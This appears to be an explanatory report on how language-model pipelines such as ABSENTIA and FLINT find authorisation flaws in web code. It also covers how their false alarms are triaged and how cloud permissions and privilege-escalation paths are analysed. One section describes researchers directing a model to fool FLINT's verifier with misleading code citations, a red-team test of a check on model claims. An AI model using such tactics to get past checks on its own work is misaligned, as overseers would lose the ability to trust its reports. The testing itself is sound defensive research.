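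Two more agents then read the routing and handler files independently. Each writes search patterns for the expressions that this application uses to declare routes, read values from requests, query the database and identify the caller. ABSENTIA combines the two sets because later stages check only the routes that at least one set matches. An ordinary program runs the patterns over the code, and another pass separates routes that share an address but use different methods, such as reading and deleting.

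The result is a graph of the application's routes. For each route, it records the file and line where the code declares it, the function that handles it, any authorisation checks, the values taken from the request and the sensitive operations the route leads to. The invoicing firm's graph would connect the invoice route to its login check, the invoice number and the database query. ABSENTIA has not yet checked whether anything is wrong.

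Each route then gets its own agent, which starts from the graph's record, reads the handler and follows its calls into other files. The agent states, in plain language, the properties that the route should guarantee. For example, the invoice route should send an invoice only to the account that owns it. The agent looks for the code that enforces this property, then tries to describe a request that violates it but that the server would still accept. Duarte and colleagues call this invariant falsification, where an invariant is a property that should always hold.

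Here the agent can easily describe a forbidden request, in which a logged-in customer asks for an invoice from another account. It reports the property, the relevant lines of code, and the request's form, conditions and expected effect. If the query had included the account condition, the agent would have found no forbidden request to describe and reported nothing. ABSENTIA never runs the application, so a maintainer still has to check whether the request works as described.

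The last stage looks for flaws that involve more than one route. While auditing a route, an agent also notes behaviour that is harmless alone but could matter in combination. For example, one route might let users store a file under any name, and another might serve files from the same place on the assumption that the application put them there. Together, the two routes let a user choose what the application sends to everyone else. ABSENTIA pairs up notes and findings that concern the same file and gives each pair to an agent, which reads both routes.

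### The test on disclosed flaws

Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on BAC-BENCH, a set of 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws from 25 open-source projects. (Liu and colleagues also use the name BAC-BENCH, for an unrelated set of 46 flaws that tests how well models repair them.) The typical application had 220 routes and 151,000 lines of server code, and the largest had 999 routes. Fifteen of the flaws were failures to check who owns an object, ten were operations with no authorisation check, and five were other access-control errors.

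The agents ran on MiniMax-2.5, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, so a company could use it without sending private code to an outside service. Its developers give a knowledge cutoff of June 2025 for the model family, though not for this exact version. The earliest of the 30 flaws became public in July 2025, so the model probably hadn't learned the answers in training.

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. An agent that used the same model but was free to explore the code in any way found 3. CodeQL and Semgrep found none, although both scanned all the relevant files and Semgrep produced an average of 213 reports per application.

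To guard against indiscriminate reporting, Duarte and colleagues also ran each tool on the version in which the developers had fixed the flaw, and gave full credit only if the tool no longer reported it. ABSENTIA passed this paired test on 17 of the 19 flaws it had reported. It still reported the other two after the fix, which means its analysis of the code was wrong. The unstructured agent passed on all 3 flaws it had reported.

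Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each report described the known flaw, without being told which tool had written the report. A security researcher repeated 85 of these decisions and agreed with 81, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 19 to 3.

### What made the difference

To find out which part of ABSENTIA mattered, Duarte and colleagues tested an intermediate version. They kept the graph and the separate agent for each route, but asked the agents only for a type of weakness and a reason.

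| Configuration | Known flaws found (of 30) | Average reports per application | Reports that a model confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured agent | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| Separate agent for each route | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| Separate agents that also state and test properties | 19 | 77 | 51% |

Auditing one route at a time produced nearly all of the improvement in recall. The unstructured agent could take up to 200 turns but used only 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs it treated the job as finished and stopped, and in the other 6 it filled its context. An agent without a count of the routes can easily stop too early.

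This comparison does not hold spending constant, however, because ABSENTIA ran a separate agent for every route and so read far more code. Restarting the unstructured agent in different parts of the application until it had spent as much might have reduced the difference. A list of routes would still be a sensible way to choose where to restart it.

Stating and testing properties uncovered only one more flaw, a difference within the variation between runs. Its main effect was to cut the number of reports by a third without losing known flaws. It is less certain whether the remaining reports were more accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 checked samples against the code and confirmed 51 per cent of the reports with this step and 41 per cent without it. But a security researcher who independently reviewed a smaller sample confirmed 42 per cent with the step and 43 per cent without it.

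By either figure, maintainers would have to read about two reports for each real defect. ABSENTIA gives most of its reports the highest confidence level, so maintainers can't use that rating to decide which reports to read first.

If half of the 77 reports for an average application in the test are right, that application contains nearly 40 real defects. Many of these might be minor, because the checkers judged whether the code supported each report, not how much harm the defect could do. Duarte and colleagues have not yet checked the reports outside their sample, and they call them candidates, not vulnerabilities.

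### What ABSENTIA missed

ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. In three cases, the search patterns never matched the vulnerable route, so no agent read it. The three routes were in applications that used different frameworks, and Duarte and colleagues found no common cause. In the other eight cases, an agent audited the right route but did not report the flaw.

A stronger model helped only a little. Duarte and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 27 vulnerable routes that MiniMax-2.5 had mapped. Sonnet reported 22 of the flaws, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, but missed one that MiniMax-2.5 had found. Sonnet also remapped the three applications with missing routes and recovered none of the missing routes.

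The choice of model may still matter. Duarte and colleagues did not run Sonnet 5 as an unstructured agent, so we don't know how many of the 30 flaws it would have found without the graph. They also did not measure how many false alarms it raised on these applications. On a separate set of artificial Python programs with injection flaws, replacing MiniMax-2.5 with Sonnet 5 reduced the share of safe cases that ABSENTIA flagged from 42 to 14 per cent and raised the share of real flaws it found from 85 to 95 per cent, at about six times the cost.

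Results also vary from one run to the next. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight applications with fewer than 100 routes. It found the known flaw every time in four applications and never in two. In the other two, it found the flaw in four and three of the five runs. On average, a single run found 68 per cent of these flaws, while five runs together found 75 per cent. Repeating the runs on the larger applications would have been expensive, so it is unknown how much those results vary.

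The benchmark provides little evidence about the stage that combines routes, because each of the 30 flaws is in a single handler. That stage produced 42 combined reports during the test. Opus 4.8 checked 13 of them as part of its sample and confirmed about half, a rate similar to that for single routes. This result is promising, but the sample is very small.

A run cost about 20 cents a route, or $44 for the median application, with a range of $2 to $316. Later runs can cost less, because ABSENTIA reuses its verdict on a route if none of the files behind it have changed. After a typical change to the code, it could reuse 37 per cent of its verdicts. It could reuse at least 70 per cent for nine applications but none for eight others, often because the change affected a file that most routes depended on. Reusing verdicts did not noticeably reduce the number of known flaws found.

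### Semgrep's measurements

Semgrep has tested models on the same class of flaw since 2025, and its results cover many more models. They warrant caution because Semgrep sells a security scanner that competes with some of the products it tests.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* describes the first of these tests, on 11 large Python applications. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, reported 59 object-reference flaws, of which 13 were real.

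Claude Code's accuracy depended heavily on where the application checked authorisation. It was right in 11 of the 16 cases where it reported a route with no protection at all. It was wrong in all 37 other cases, where the authorisation logic was spread across several files or ran automatically as part of the framework. In one typical example, the route appeared to return any project by number, but it called a function in another file that refused callers who did not own the project. The agent had judged the route without following that call. ABSENTIA's route agents have to look for the enforcing code before they report anything, which should prevent some of these mistakes.

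By 2026, precision had improved much more than recall. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on four codebases with 144 known object-reference flaws. The models received a prompt that explained the flaw and suggested a search strategy, but no list of routes. These are some of the results:

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 77% |
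| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 76% |
| GLM 5.2 | 16% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 89% |

Most reports were right, but even Opus 5 missed more than half of the flaws. The OpenAI models had already improved quickly. In Semgrep's July 2026 test, the GPT-5.6 models had more than twice the recall of GPT-5.5, but lower precision.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Less than two weeks earlier, Semgrep's August 2026 article on GLM-5.3 reported 59 per cent recall for Opus 5, with similar precision, on what Semgrep describes as the same benchmark. The later article doesn't explain the drop to 38 per cent, though Semgrep says elsewhere that results for this class of flaw vary considerably between runs.

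The headline comparison with Claude Mythos is weaker still. Semgrep reported 14 per cent recall for Mythos, below most of the other models. But Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which searches for many kinds of vulnerability, and Semgrep used a model to score the product's reports but fixed matching rules to score the others. The result reflects the product's settings at least as much as the model's ability.

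Comparisons of one model in different harnesses are more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 20 per cent with a prompt alone and 61 per cent in Semgrep's own harness, which first lists an application's routes and then directs the model to them. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. Semgrep ran this test only once, but the result agrees with Duarte and colleagues' finding about auditing route by route. Yang and colleagues' FLINT system, which uses a conventional program to verify the checks that a model cites, likewise detected 85 per cent of vulnerable versions. The same model detected 47 per cent when it audited the code directly.

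The advantage of a harness may shrink as models improve. Semgrep's harness had 60 per cent recall and 58 per cent precision in August 2026. If the higher figures for Opus 5 are right, it achieved almost the same recall and better precision with a prompt alone, but if the lower figures are right, the harness found far more flaws. Semgrep reports that the harness found 63 real flaws that Mythos missed, 40 of them in all three of its runs.

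### The flaws that every model misses

An average over several codebases can hide very poor results on a difficult one. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested five models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the application where models had done worst. Each model scanned the application five times. It contained 27 known object-reference flaws. A typical scan found about 15 per cent of them, and every scan missed the same 19.

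The models seemed to understand the flaws they reported. When Semgrep repaired a reported flaw and scanned the code again, the models no longer reported it. When Semgrep replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones, the models still reported most of the flaws, so they were probably not just reacting to familiar names.

About half of the missed flaws were hard to see because the ownership check belonged deep inside a long function or several calls away from the route. The others were simple, but the models overlooked them on routes that handle documents, prompts and tools, even though they found the same mistake on routes that download files. According to Semgrep, models have learned to recognise insecure file downloads because they are the textbook example, but haven't learned the general rule.

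Another possible explanation is that an agent choosing what to read opens the file-download code first because it looks risky, and never examines the document routes closely. Giving every route its own agent would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help if the model reads the document route and still misses the flaw. In eight of ABSENTIA's 11 misses, the model read the relevant code but didn't recognize the flaw.

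GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends running its AI-based scanner several times, possibly with different models, because a second run can produce entirely different results. But repeated scans would have helped little on Semgrep's difficult application. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found almost the same flaws each time. The open-weight models varied more, but all five models together found only 8 of the 27 flaws, one more than the best model found alone. Semgrep's harness found two of the remaining 19.

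## How are real flaws separated from false alarms?

A stronger model checked a sample of ABSENTIA's reports against the code and confirmed only about half of them, so someone has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. This can be slow for authorisation flaws, because the check that a report says is missing may be in another file. An engineer can reject a report as soon as she finds one working check, but to confirm it she has to rule out every place where a check could be.

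A control elsewhere, which security engineers call a compensating control, may also make up for a missing check. For example, the firm's network might let only two finance staff reach an old reporting route, and both are allowed to see every invoice. The flaw is still in the code and will matter if somebody later opens the route to customers, so it usually makes sense to give the report a lower priority and write down why.

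Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and accept a check that restricts nothing. This is more dangerous than a false alarm, because nobody looks at the route again. Asking a second model helps catch careless errors, but it may well misread the same code that the first one did.

### A permission test that examines the wrong details

Yang and colleagues found a good example in a popular open-source business-intelligence platform. Its users can create personal access tokens that let scripts log in on their behalf, and one route deletes a token by its identifier. Before deleting the token, the code uses the platform's permission library to check whether the caller may delete it, and rejects the request if not. The check uses the correct library, action and object type.

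However, the library checks a description of the token that the code supplies, without looking up the token itself. The code fills in the caller's own organisation and user number, along with the identifier from the request, so the token always appears to belong to the caller and the check always passes. The code then deletes whichever stored token has that identifier. Any logged-in user who knew the identifier of someone else's token could delete it, even in another organisation, and the victim's scripts would stop working.

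The check compared the caller's identity with an owner field that had been filled in with that same identity, so it always passed. The fix is to read the stored token first and check its real owner. A neighbouring route, which replaces an old token with a new one, already searched only the caller's own tokens.

Yang and colleagues showed this code to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and asked it to find authorisation flaws, and it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, the model cited the permission test.

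### How FLINT checks a model's work

Yang and colleagues designed FLINT to prevent this kind of mistake and tested it in October and November 2026. A language model proposes facts about the code, but only a conventional program, the verifier, determines whether a check protects the data.

The model starts by listing the functions that handle requests, and FLINT discards any name that doesn't exist in the code. For each function, FLINT gathers the surrounding code that might matter, including the guards attached to the route and the functions that the handler calls, up to two calls deep. The model then fills in a form, the authorisation certificate, with three kinds of entry:

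- the expression that identifies the caller;
- every stored object that the request selects, and every place where the code reads, creates, changes or deletes one;
- every check that the model believes restricts the caller, with its line number and an exact quotation.

The prompt forbids the model to say whether the route is vulnerable. FLINT's verifier accepts each data access the model lists as something that needs a guard, since a mistaken entry can at worst cause a false alarm. But it accepts a listed check only after proving it from the code. Yang and colleagues point out that other systems combining models with program analysis usually do the reverse. They verify the bugs that a model proposes but accept its dismissals without proof, which works badly for authorisation because a plausible check can easily mislead a model.

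To prove a check, the verifier traces each value in it back to its origin, through variables and function calls. A value may come from the caller's login, a part of the request that the sender controls, a stored record or a constant. An ordinary ownership check compares a value from the login with one from the stored record. In the token example, the values in the description came only from the login and the request, not the stored token, so the verifier rejected the check. The verifier also confirms that the quoted line exists and tests the other conditions of complete mediation. It accepts either a check that ends the request or a query that excludes other people's records.

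A proved check gives the caller a level of authority over a particular object. The levels are ordered, so the verifier can compare them as numbers.

| Level | Value | Example of what establishes it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Logging in | Nothing |
| Read | 1 | A permission whose name mentions only viewing | Reading |
| Write | 2 | A permission to edit the object | Reading, creating, changing, deleting |
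| Full | 3 | A comparison with the object's owner | The same operations |

The caller starts at zero. The verifier follows each path through the code, raises the level when the path passes a proved check, and keeps the lower level when two paths join. It clears an access only if:

authority over the object ≥ authority that the operation needs

Suppose the firm's route for deleting invoices compares the invoice's owner with the caller and refuses the request if they differ. Refused requests never reach the deletion, so the only path that does has level 3. Deletion needs at least level 2, so the verifier clears it. Now suppose the route makes the comparison only for requests from the phone app. One path then reaches the deletion at level 3 and the other at level 0. Since min(3, 0) = 0, the verifier doesn't clear the deletion, even though the ownership check is correct.

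A check must also come before the action takes effect. A deletion takes effect at once, so a check after it is useless. A read takes effect only when the data leaves the route, so the code can safely fetch an invoice, check its owner and then send it. When Yang and colleagues switched off the path analysis, FLINT detected 49 vulnerable routes instead of 61. The 12 it missed contained a real check in the wrong place, or one that the sender of the request could avoid.

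FLINT can't always tell whether a check works, for instance when the check is in a library whose code it doesn't have. The verifier therefore does the calculation twice, first counting only proved checks and then also assuming that most of the undecided ones work. It clears an access that passes the first calculation and reports a definite finding for one that fails both. An access that fails the first but passes the second becomes a lead for a person to investigate.

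Finally, the verifier fetches any code it found missing and sends the model an objection for each uncleared access. The model can cite another check, describe an attack, argue that the access needs no guard, or report that it lacks enough code. Any new check must be proved like the earlier ones. The model first cited the misleading permission test as a defence at this stage, and the verifier rejected it.

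In FLINT, the model's argument against a finding isn't enough to remove it. On a commerce platform, staff with permission to manage customers could change any user's email address, including an administrator's, and then reset that user's password. The model's answer was that no further guard was necessary. But that permission didn't establish whose accounts staff could change, so FLINT kept the finding in its report, though with a low rank.

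### FLINT's results

Yang and colleagues used FLINT to search 57 open-source applications and found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of them. They confirmed each flaw by attacking their own copy of the application, using two accounts with the fewest privileges the route allowed. They have reported all 112 to the developers, and Mattermost, which makes workplace messaging software, has confirmed one.

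In 40 of the 112 cases, the code had no relevant check. In 41 it checked the wrong object, in 12 it trusted an identity that the sender had supplied, and in 9 a failed check didn't stop the request. In most of the remaining 10, the check was too weak or covered only some of the records. Misleading checks are therefore common, at least among the flaws that FLINT is good at finding.

For a fairer measure, Yang and colleagues collected two versions of each of 69 routes from 35 projects, from before and after the developers fixed a known access-control flaw. As in the paired test of ABSENTIA, a good detector reports only the earlier version. The percentages below are averages across projects, because one project supplied 15 of the pairs.

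| Method (all use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | Vulnerable versions reported | Fixed versions reported | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| FLINT, highest-ranked findings only | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| Model alone, given the same code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Model's certificate, mostly taken on trust | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
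| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

FLINT flagged far more of the vulnerable versions than the model alone, but also more than twice as many of the fixed ones. Counting only its highest-ranked findings, where the model conceded the flaw and described an attack, FLINT matched the recall of the model alone with less than half as many false alarms. Filling in certificates without checking them produced the most false alarms of all, which suggests that the verifier contributed much of the benefit.

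FLINT compares less well with general coding agents than with the model alone. Claude Code and Codex CLI, both running the same model, told more pairs apart than FLINT did. They could read the whole repository, and they often recognised a new guard that FLINT could not prove. FLINT's main advantage was its lower cost, as Claude Code cost four to five times as much per route.

FLINT identified the exact place where an attack would succeed for 28 of 41 flaws that Yang and colleagues had found themselves, compared with 21 for Claude Code and 23 for Codex CLI. This set may favour FLINT, and Yang and colleagues also improved the program while running it on their test data, so it could score lower on unfamiliar code. When the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced the original model, FLINT told apart 29.6 per cent of pairs, down from 62.8 per cent. Yang and colleagues had written their prompts with the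 smaller model, and the larger one more often listed no data accesses.

FLINT's results also vary between runs because the model doesn't fill in the certificate the same way each time. A second set of certificates again produced 61 reports on vulnerable versions, but the number on fixed versions rose from 21 to 34.

### Why a low false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms

Most routes in a normal application are safe, so even a modest error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose an application has 200 routes and 10 of them are vulnerable. At its rates for all definite findings, FLINT would report 8 or 9 of the vulnerable routes and about 52 of the 190 safe ones, so only one report in seven would be right. The highest-ranked findings alone would include about 5 correct reports and 9 false alarms, which is much easier to review but misses half of the flaws.

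These calculations assume that ordinary safe routes resemble recently repaired ones, which may not be true. FLINT's results on five whole applications were no more encouraging. It cleared 43 per cent of their 786 request handlers and attached a definite finding to 49 per cent. FLINT's report is useful only because it ranks the findings. Yang and colleagues read all 24 findings in which the model had accepted the flaw as real. They judged 8 to be real or plausible, 7 to have little impact and 9 to be wrong.

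Five of those nine mistakes concerned behaviour that the developers intended. Better tracing of values wouldn't have prevented them, because the verifier can prove that an access is unrestricted, but whether it should be restricted depends on the application's policy. Static analysers fail for lack of the same information.

Dynamic testers replay a suspect request while logged in as a second customer, so they don't have to search the code for a hidden access check. If the request succeeds, somebody still has to decide whether the firm meant to allow it.

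### Can false evidence fool the verifier?

FLINT is safe to rely on only if a wrong claim can't clear a vulnerable route. Yang and colleagues first tested this with 2,926 fabricated claims that quoted real code and misrepresented it as a check. Some presented the data access as its own guard, and others presented a test of the caller's role as a test of ownership. None cleared an access known to be unguarded. Four cleared an access on one route, but FLINT had reported that access by mistake, and those four claims turned out to be true.

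They then told a model to get the verifier to clear every disputed access by citing any real code that might pass for a restriction, and showed it the verifier's reasons for rejecting its claims. The model made 50,903 claims over 34 rounds, and none led the final version of the verifier to clear an access known to be unguarded.

In the first round, before Yang and colleagues had strengthened the verifier, the model cleared 3 of the 34 known vulnerabilities it attacked. They turned each successful trick into a new rule and continued. A later round exposed a weakness in a version they had already declared final, and they expect that more rounds could expose others. The experiment therefore supports the general approach but doesn't show that the current rules are complete.

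Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that FLINT never clears an access merely because the model says it is safe. The argument needs five assumptions:

1. When the verifier follows a function call, it has identified the function that will really run.
2. The expression that the model names as the caller does refer to the logged-in user.
3. A permission function that appears to decide whether the caller may use an object really does decide this, at the level the model states.
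4. A restricted query, or a link to a parent object, gives the caller as much authority as the model states, unless the code contradicts it.
5. Guards attached to a route run before the route's handler.

The third and fourth are the hardest to be sure of, because they depend on what the application's permissions are supposed to mean. A permission called "manage" might allow editing in one application and only changing display settings in another. FLINT prompts the model to reconsider some of these cases but has no independent source for the answer.

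The argument also covers only the data accesses that the model listed, so the verifier never examines any that the model overlooked. FLINT missed one mass-assignment flaw this way. In the five whole applications, about 3 per cent of the cleared handlers called code that might contain an unlisted access. Clearing a route is therefore good evidence that the accesses on its certificate are secure, but somewhat weaker evidence that the whole route is.

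### The British government's exercise

Government teams in Britain have tried less formal ways of filtering reports. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier models to search the government's public code. Nine organisations took part over a month. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) reports 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, excluding staff time spent building the tools and checking the results.

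The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them design their own methods. One team sent each repository through six agents in turn, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent read and challenged the previous one's work. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's severity after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. Someone reading only one file would miss this kind of compensating control.

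Another team first ran four conventional scanners, including Semgrep, and combined their output into a ranked list. A model used the list as leads while checking the source code against standard catalogues of weaknesses. Other agents then checked whether separate findings could combine into an attack path, a sequence of weaknesses that leads to a target. The last stage was to determine which findings were viable.

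Starting from scanners gives the model definite places to look, and scans are easy to repeat. But scanners rarely detect a missing ownership check, so finding authorisation flaws still depends on how much code the model reads beyond the places they flag. The chain of six agents doesn't have that limitation, but each extra reviewer might discard a real flaw. If four successive reviewers each wrongly rejected one real flaw in twenty, almost a fifth of the real flaws would be lost. FLINT avoids this by moving doubtful findings down the list instead of removing them.

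The case study doesn't report each pipeline's false alarms or missed flaws, so we can't tell which pipeline was better. It does report that the strongest results came from models given narrow tasks within a structured process, and that many models performed similarly when the process was good. This fits the results for ABSENTIA and Semgrep's harness, but the hackathon wasn't a controlled experiment, since teams built on each other's best ideas every week.

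People still made the important decisions. In the six-agent pipeline, a team member checked every line, confirmed again that the weakness was exposed, and dealt with false positives before escalating anything. Throughout the exercise, human experts also divided the problem and supplied context missing from the code. Departments then had to decide which findings to fix first and put the repairs through their usual process.

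One critical finding involved an automated job in the repository of a major digital service. The job ran when somebody commented on a proposed code change, and it treated part of the comment as code. An outsider could have run code on the machine running the job and perhaps stolen the secrets available to the job. The usual protection against unknown contributors was in place, but it applied to the proposed change, not to comments. A reviewer who saw only that the protection existed could have dismissed the report as a false alarm. The general fix is to treat comments as plain text, let only trusted people start the job, and give the job fewer permissions.

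Some of the 407 findings were already known, and other controls had reduced their risk, so not all of them were exploitable vulnerabilities. News reports have tended to omit this distinction, as in Muncaster's (2026) headline, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. The government says it fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

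A second pilot followed, and by October the two had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the total had reached 1,352 findings from 548 repositories in 18 departments by December. The government has allocated another £24 million to extend the work but has not published a breakdown by severity, so it is hard to tell from the total how much danger the departments were in.

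### Who does the checking

Triage means deciding which reports are real, how serious they are and which to fix first. *When AI Leaves the Lab* found that agents report possible flaws much faster than people can validate them, and that weak filtering shifts the work to security teams that are already stretched.

If an engineer spent half an hour on each of ABSENTIA's reports on an average application, she would need about a working week to check them all and would spend about half of it on false alarms. Half an hour is a guess and may be too little. FLINT fills in a certificate for about 0.6 cents. Producing another report now costs so little that the number of reports is no longer a sensible measure of progress.

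Maintainers of open-source software may receive reports from strangers who used a model and did not check its answer. Senders can do much of the checking first by testing the flaw on a local copy. If the report includes a successful test, like those behind FLINT's 112 flaws, the maintainer does not have to prove that no guard exists. The maintainer still has to do all of that work if the report just says "missing authorisation", even when ten people who ran the same model send such reports.

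The NCSC's *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (May 2026) advises organisations to first ask what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to achieve it. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC warns that finding vulnerabilities doesn't automatically make an organisation safer, and can make matters worse if nobody has a process for managing, prioritising and fixing them. For most organisations, installing existing patches and controlling unauthorised access still matter more than looking for unknown flaws.

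The NCSC wants teams to concentrate on what attackers can exploit. The public CVE catalogue added more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025. The US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack grew by about 400, equal to roughly 1 per cent of the CVE total. Around 40 of those, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the CVE total, were unknown to defenders when attackers first used them.

These figures are a good argument against treating every report as an emergency, but they apply mainly to products that many organisations use. The invoicing firm's missing ownership check would probably never get a CVE entry, since the code runs only on the firm's own servers. The firm therefore has to judge for itself who can reach the route and what they would get, rather than wait to see whether the flaw appears on a list of known attacks.

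The guidance recommends starting with the systems that outsiders can reach, and using both AI and human review to verify the results. It also covers the risks of the search itself, including where a hosted model sends and stores private code, what permissions the model has, and whether it can access live systems. Giving an agent broad access to look for excessive permissions adds another principal whose access could be misused.

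Even with a perfectly accurate list, an organisation would still have to repair the flaws. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, the NCSC has separately told organisations to expect a wave of patches that address decades of technical debt, or maintenance they have put off. So its ten questions include advice on knowing what software an organisation has, what that software depends on and how each part is patched. Grouping reports by cause would also help the invoicing firm, since one shared ownership check might resolve thirty of them at once and save the engineer from arguing over the priority of each.

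## How do models find excessive permissions and link them into attack paths?

The invoicing firm's export job runs under a broader role than it needs. To judge how dangerous that is, a reviewer has to find out what the role can really do, what the job needs, and which other roles an intruder could reach from there. Models can help with all three, although conventional programs do some of this work better.

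### What a role can really do

A cloud provider combines several layers of policy whenever a program asks to do something. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the main ones:

| Layer | Effect on the export job |
|---|---|
| Policy attached to the role | Allows the actions it lists |
| Policy attached to a resource, such as a storage folder | Can allow further actions on that resource |
| Permissions boundary, a ceiling that an administrator sets for the role | Removes any action it does not also allow |
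| Organisation rules, which cover all of a company's accounts | Remove any action they do not also allow |
| Explicit denial, in any layer | Removes an action whatever the other layers allow |

AWS refuses anything that no policy allows. What remains after all the layers is the role's effective permissions. For a role like the export job's:

effective = ((role's grants ∪ resources' grants) ∩ boundary ∩ organisation rules) − explicit denials

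Here ∪ combines two sets and ∩ keeps only what both contain.

Suppose the role's own policy allows 45 actions and the storage folder's policy allows 3 more. The boundary leaves out 6 of the 45, and an organisation rule explicitly denies another 2. The job can then perform 48 − 6 − 2 = 40 actions. Someone who read only the role's policy would count 45, including 8 the job can't perform, and would miss the 3 that the folder's policy allows.

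The formula also has exceptions, which AWS (2025) describes. If the folder's policy names the role, the boundary limits what that policy grants. If the policy instead names one session of the role, the boundary blocks access only if it explicitly denies it. For most resources, a grant in either the role's policy or the resource's policy is enough, but an encryption key's own policy must allow the access.

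The same difficulty arises in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines. *JANUS* (2026) explains that a program's permissions depend on its service account, the roles, and the bindings that connect the two. One kind of binding grants a role within a single section of the cluster, and another grants it across the whole cluster. The role's text is the same in both cases, so a model that reads only the role can't tell whether it is dangerous.

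A model may also describe a policy fluently but incorrectly. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) tested models on reconstructing cloud policies. It measured how closely the reconstructed policies agreed with the originals on which resource names they matched, for names up to a fixed length. It concludes that a model's claims about a policy need this kind of check, because a good explanation is not evidence of a correct policy. Policy layers combine by fixed rules, so it makes sense to have a conventional program calculate the result and to use the model for questions of purpose, such as why an export job would need to delete anything.

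### One permission in forty

A principal's excess permissions are those it holds minus those it needs:

excess = effective permissions − needed permissions

The export job holds 40 permissions and uses 6, so 34 are excess, provided it needs nothing it hasn't yet used. If it also builds an archive every January, a reviewer who checks only its June activity will underestimate the permissions it needs.

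The danger depends more on whether any of the 34 permissions leads to privilege escalation (gaining permissions beyond those one was given) than on how many there are. Most of them might only let the job list folders or read usage statistics.

Security engineers analyse attack paths with a graph. Each principal is a node, and an edge runs from A to B if A can act as B. This may be because B's role accepts A directly, because A can change the code of a program that runs as B, or because A can start a new program and give it B's role. An intruder who controls A can use the permissions of every principal reachable from A through any number of edges.

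Suppose 33 of the export job's excess permissions are harmless, and the last one lets it replace the code of the firm's deployment program. That program runs under a role with 200 other permissions, including permission to change the database and create staff accounts. An intruder in the export job could then use 240 permissions. The firm could reduce the role in several ways:

| Change to the export role | Permissions it holds | Permissions an intruder could use |
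|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 240 |
| Remove the 33 harmless ones | 7 | 207 |
| Remove only the one that leads to the deployment role | 39 | 39 |
| Remove all 34 | 6 | 6 |

Removing the 33 harmless permissions eliminates 97 per cent of the excess but leaves the intruder with almost all the same access. An engineer with time for only one change should therefore choose it using the attack graph rather than the number of excess permissions it would remove.

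Once the graph exists, a conventional program can search it quickly. Knowing which permissions create edges is harder, since AWS has thousands of actions and some grant power in ways their names don't suggest. Datadog, a monitoring company, maintains a public catalogue of AWS escalation paths. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* quotes Datadog's finding that 27 of the 65 paths then listed could not be detected by any of the open-source tools it evaluated.

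Models can help extend such catalogues. Art (2026), in *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow*, reported more than a dozen new paths. Because models also propose paths that don't work, he tested each one automatically in a laboratory account before publishing it. Each path that passes becomes a rule that ordinary scanners can apply to every customer without a model.

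Tools also miss paths because they examine one principal at a time, according to *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025). A role may lead to a second role that leads to a third, and a tool that stops after one step won't find the third. Two principals may also be able to do together what neither can do alone, for example if one can only change a program and the other can only start it. A graph whose nodes are single principals has no edge for this combination. Adding a node for every pair would fix that, but 100 principals make 4,950 pairs, and some attacks may need three principals.

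### How much excess real applications have

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) is the most detailed recent measurement of excess permissions, and it doesn't use a language model. It covers 789 open-source serverless applications on AWS. In a serverless application, the developer supplies small functions and the cloud provider runs each one when something calls it. Each function has a role much like the export job's.

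Their program, PrivLess, estimates what a function needs from its source code, because records of past activity miss code that nobody has yet triggered. It works in four steps:

1. CodeQL, the static analyser, finds every call that the function makes to a cloud service, including calls through other parts of the application.
2. PrivLess looks up the permission for each call in a table that it has compiled from AWS's documentation and software libraries. Six methods of extraction vote on each entry.
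3. It compares the result with the developer's own policy. It drops any inferred permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application already works, and restores some granted ones that the analysis may have missed.
4. It subtracts what the function needs from what the policy grants.

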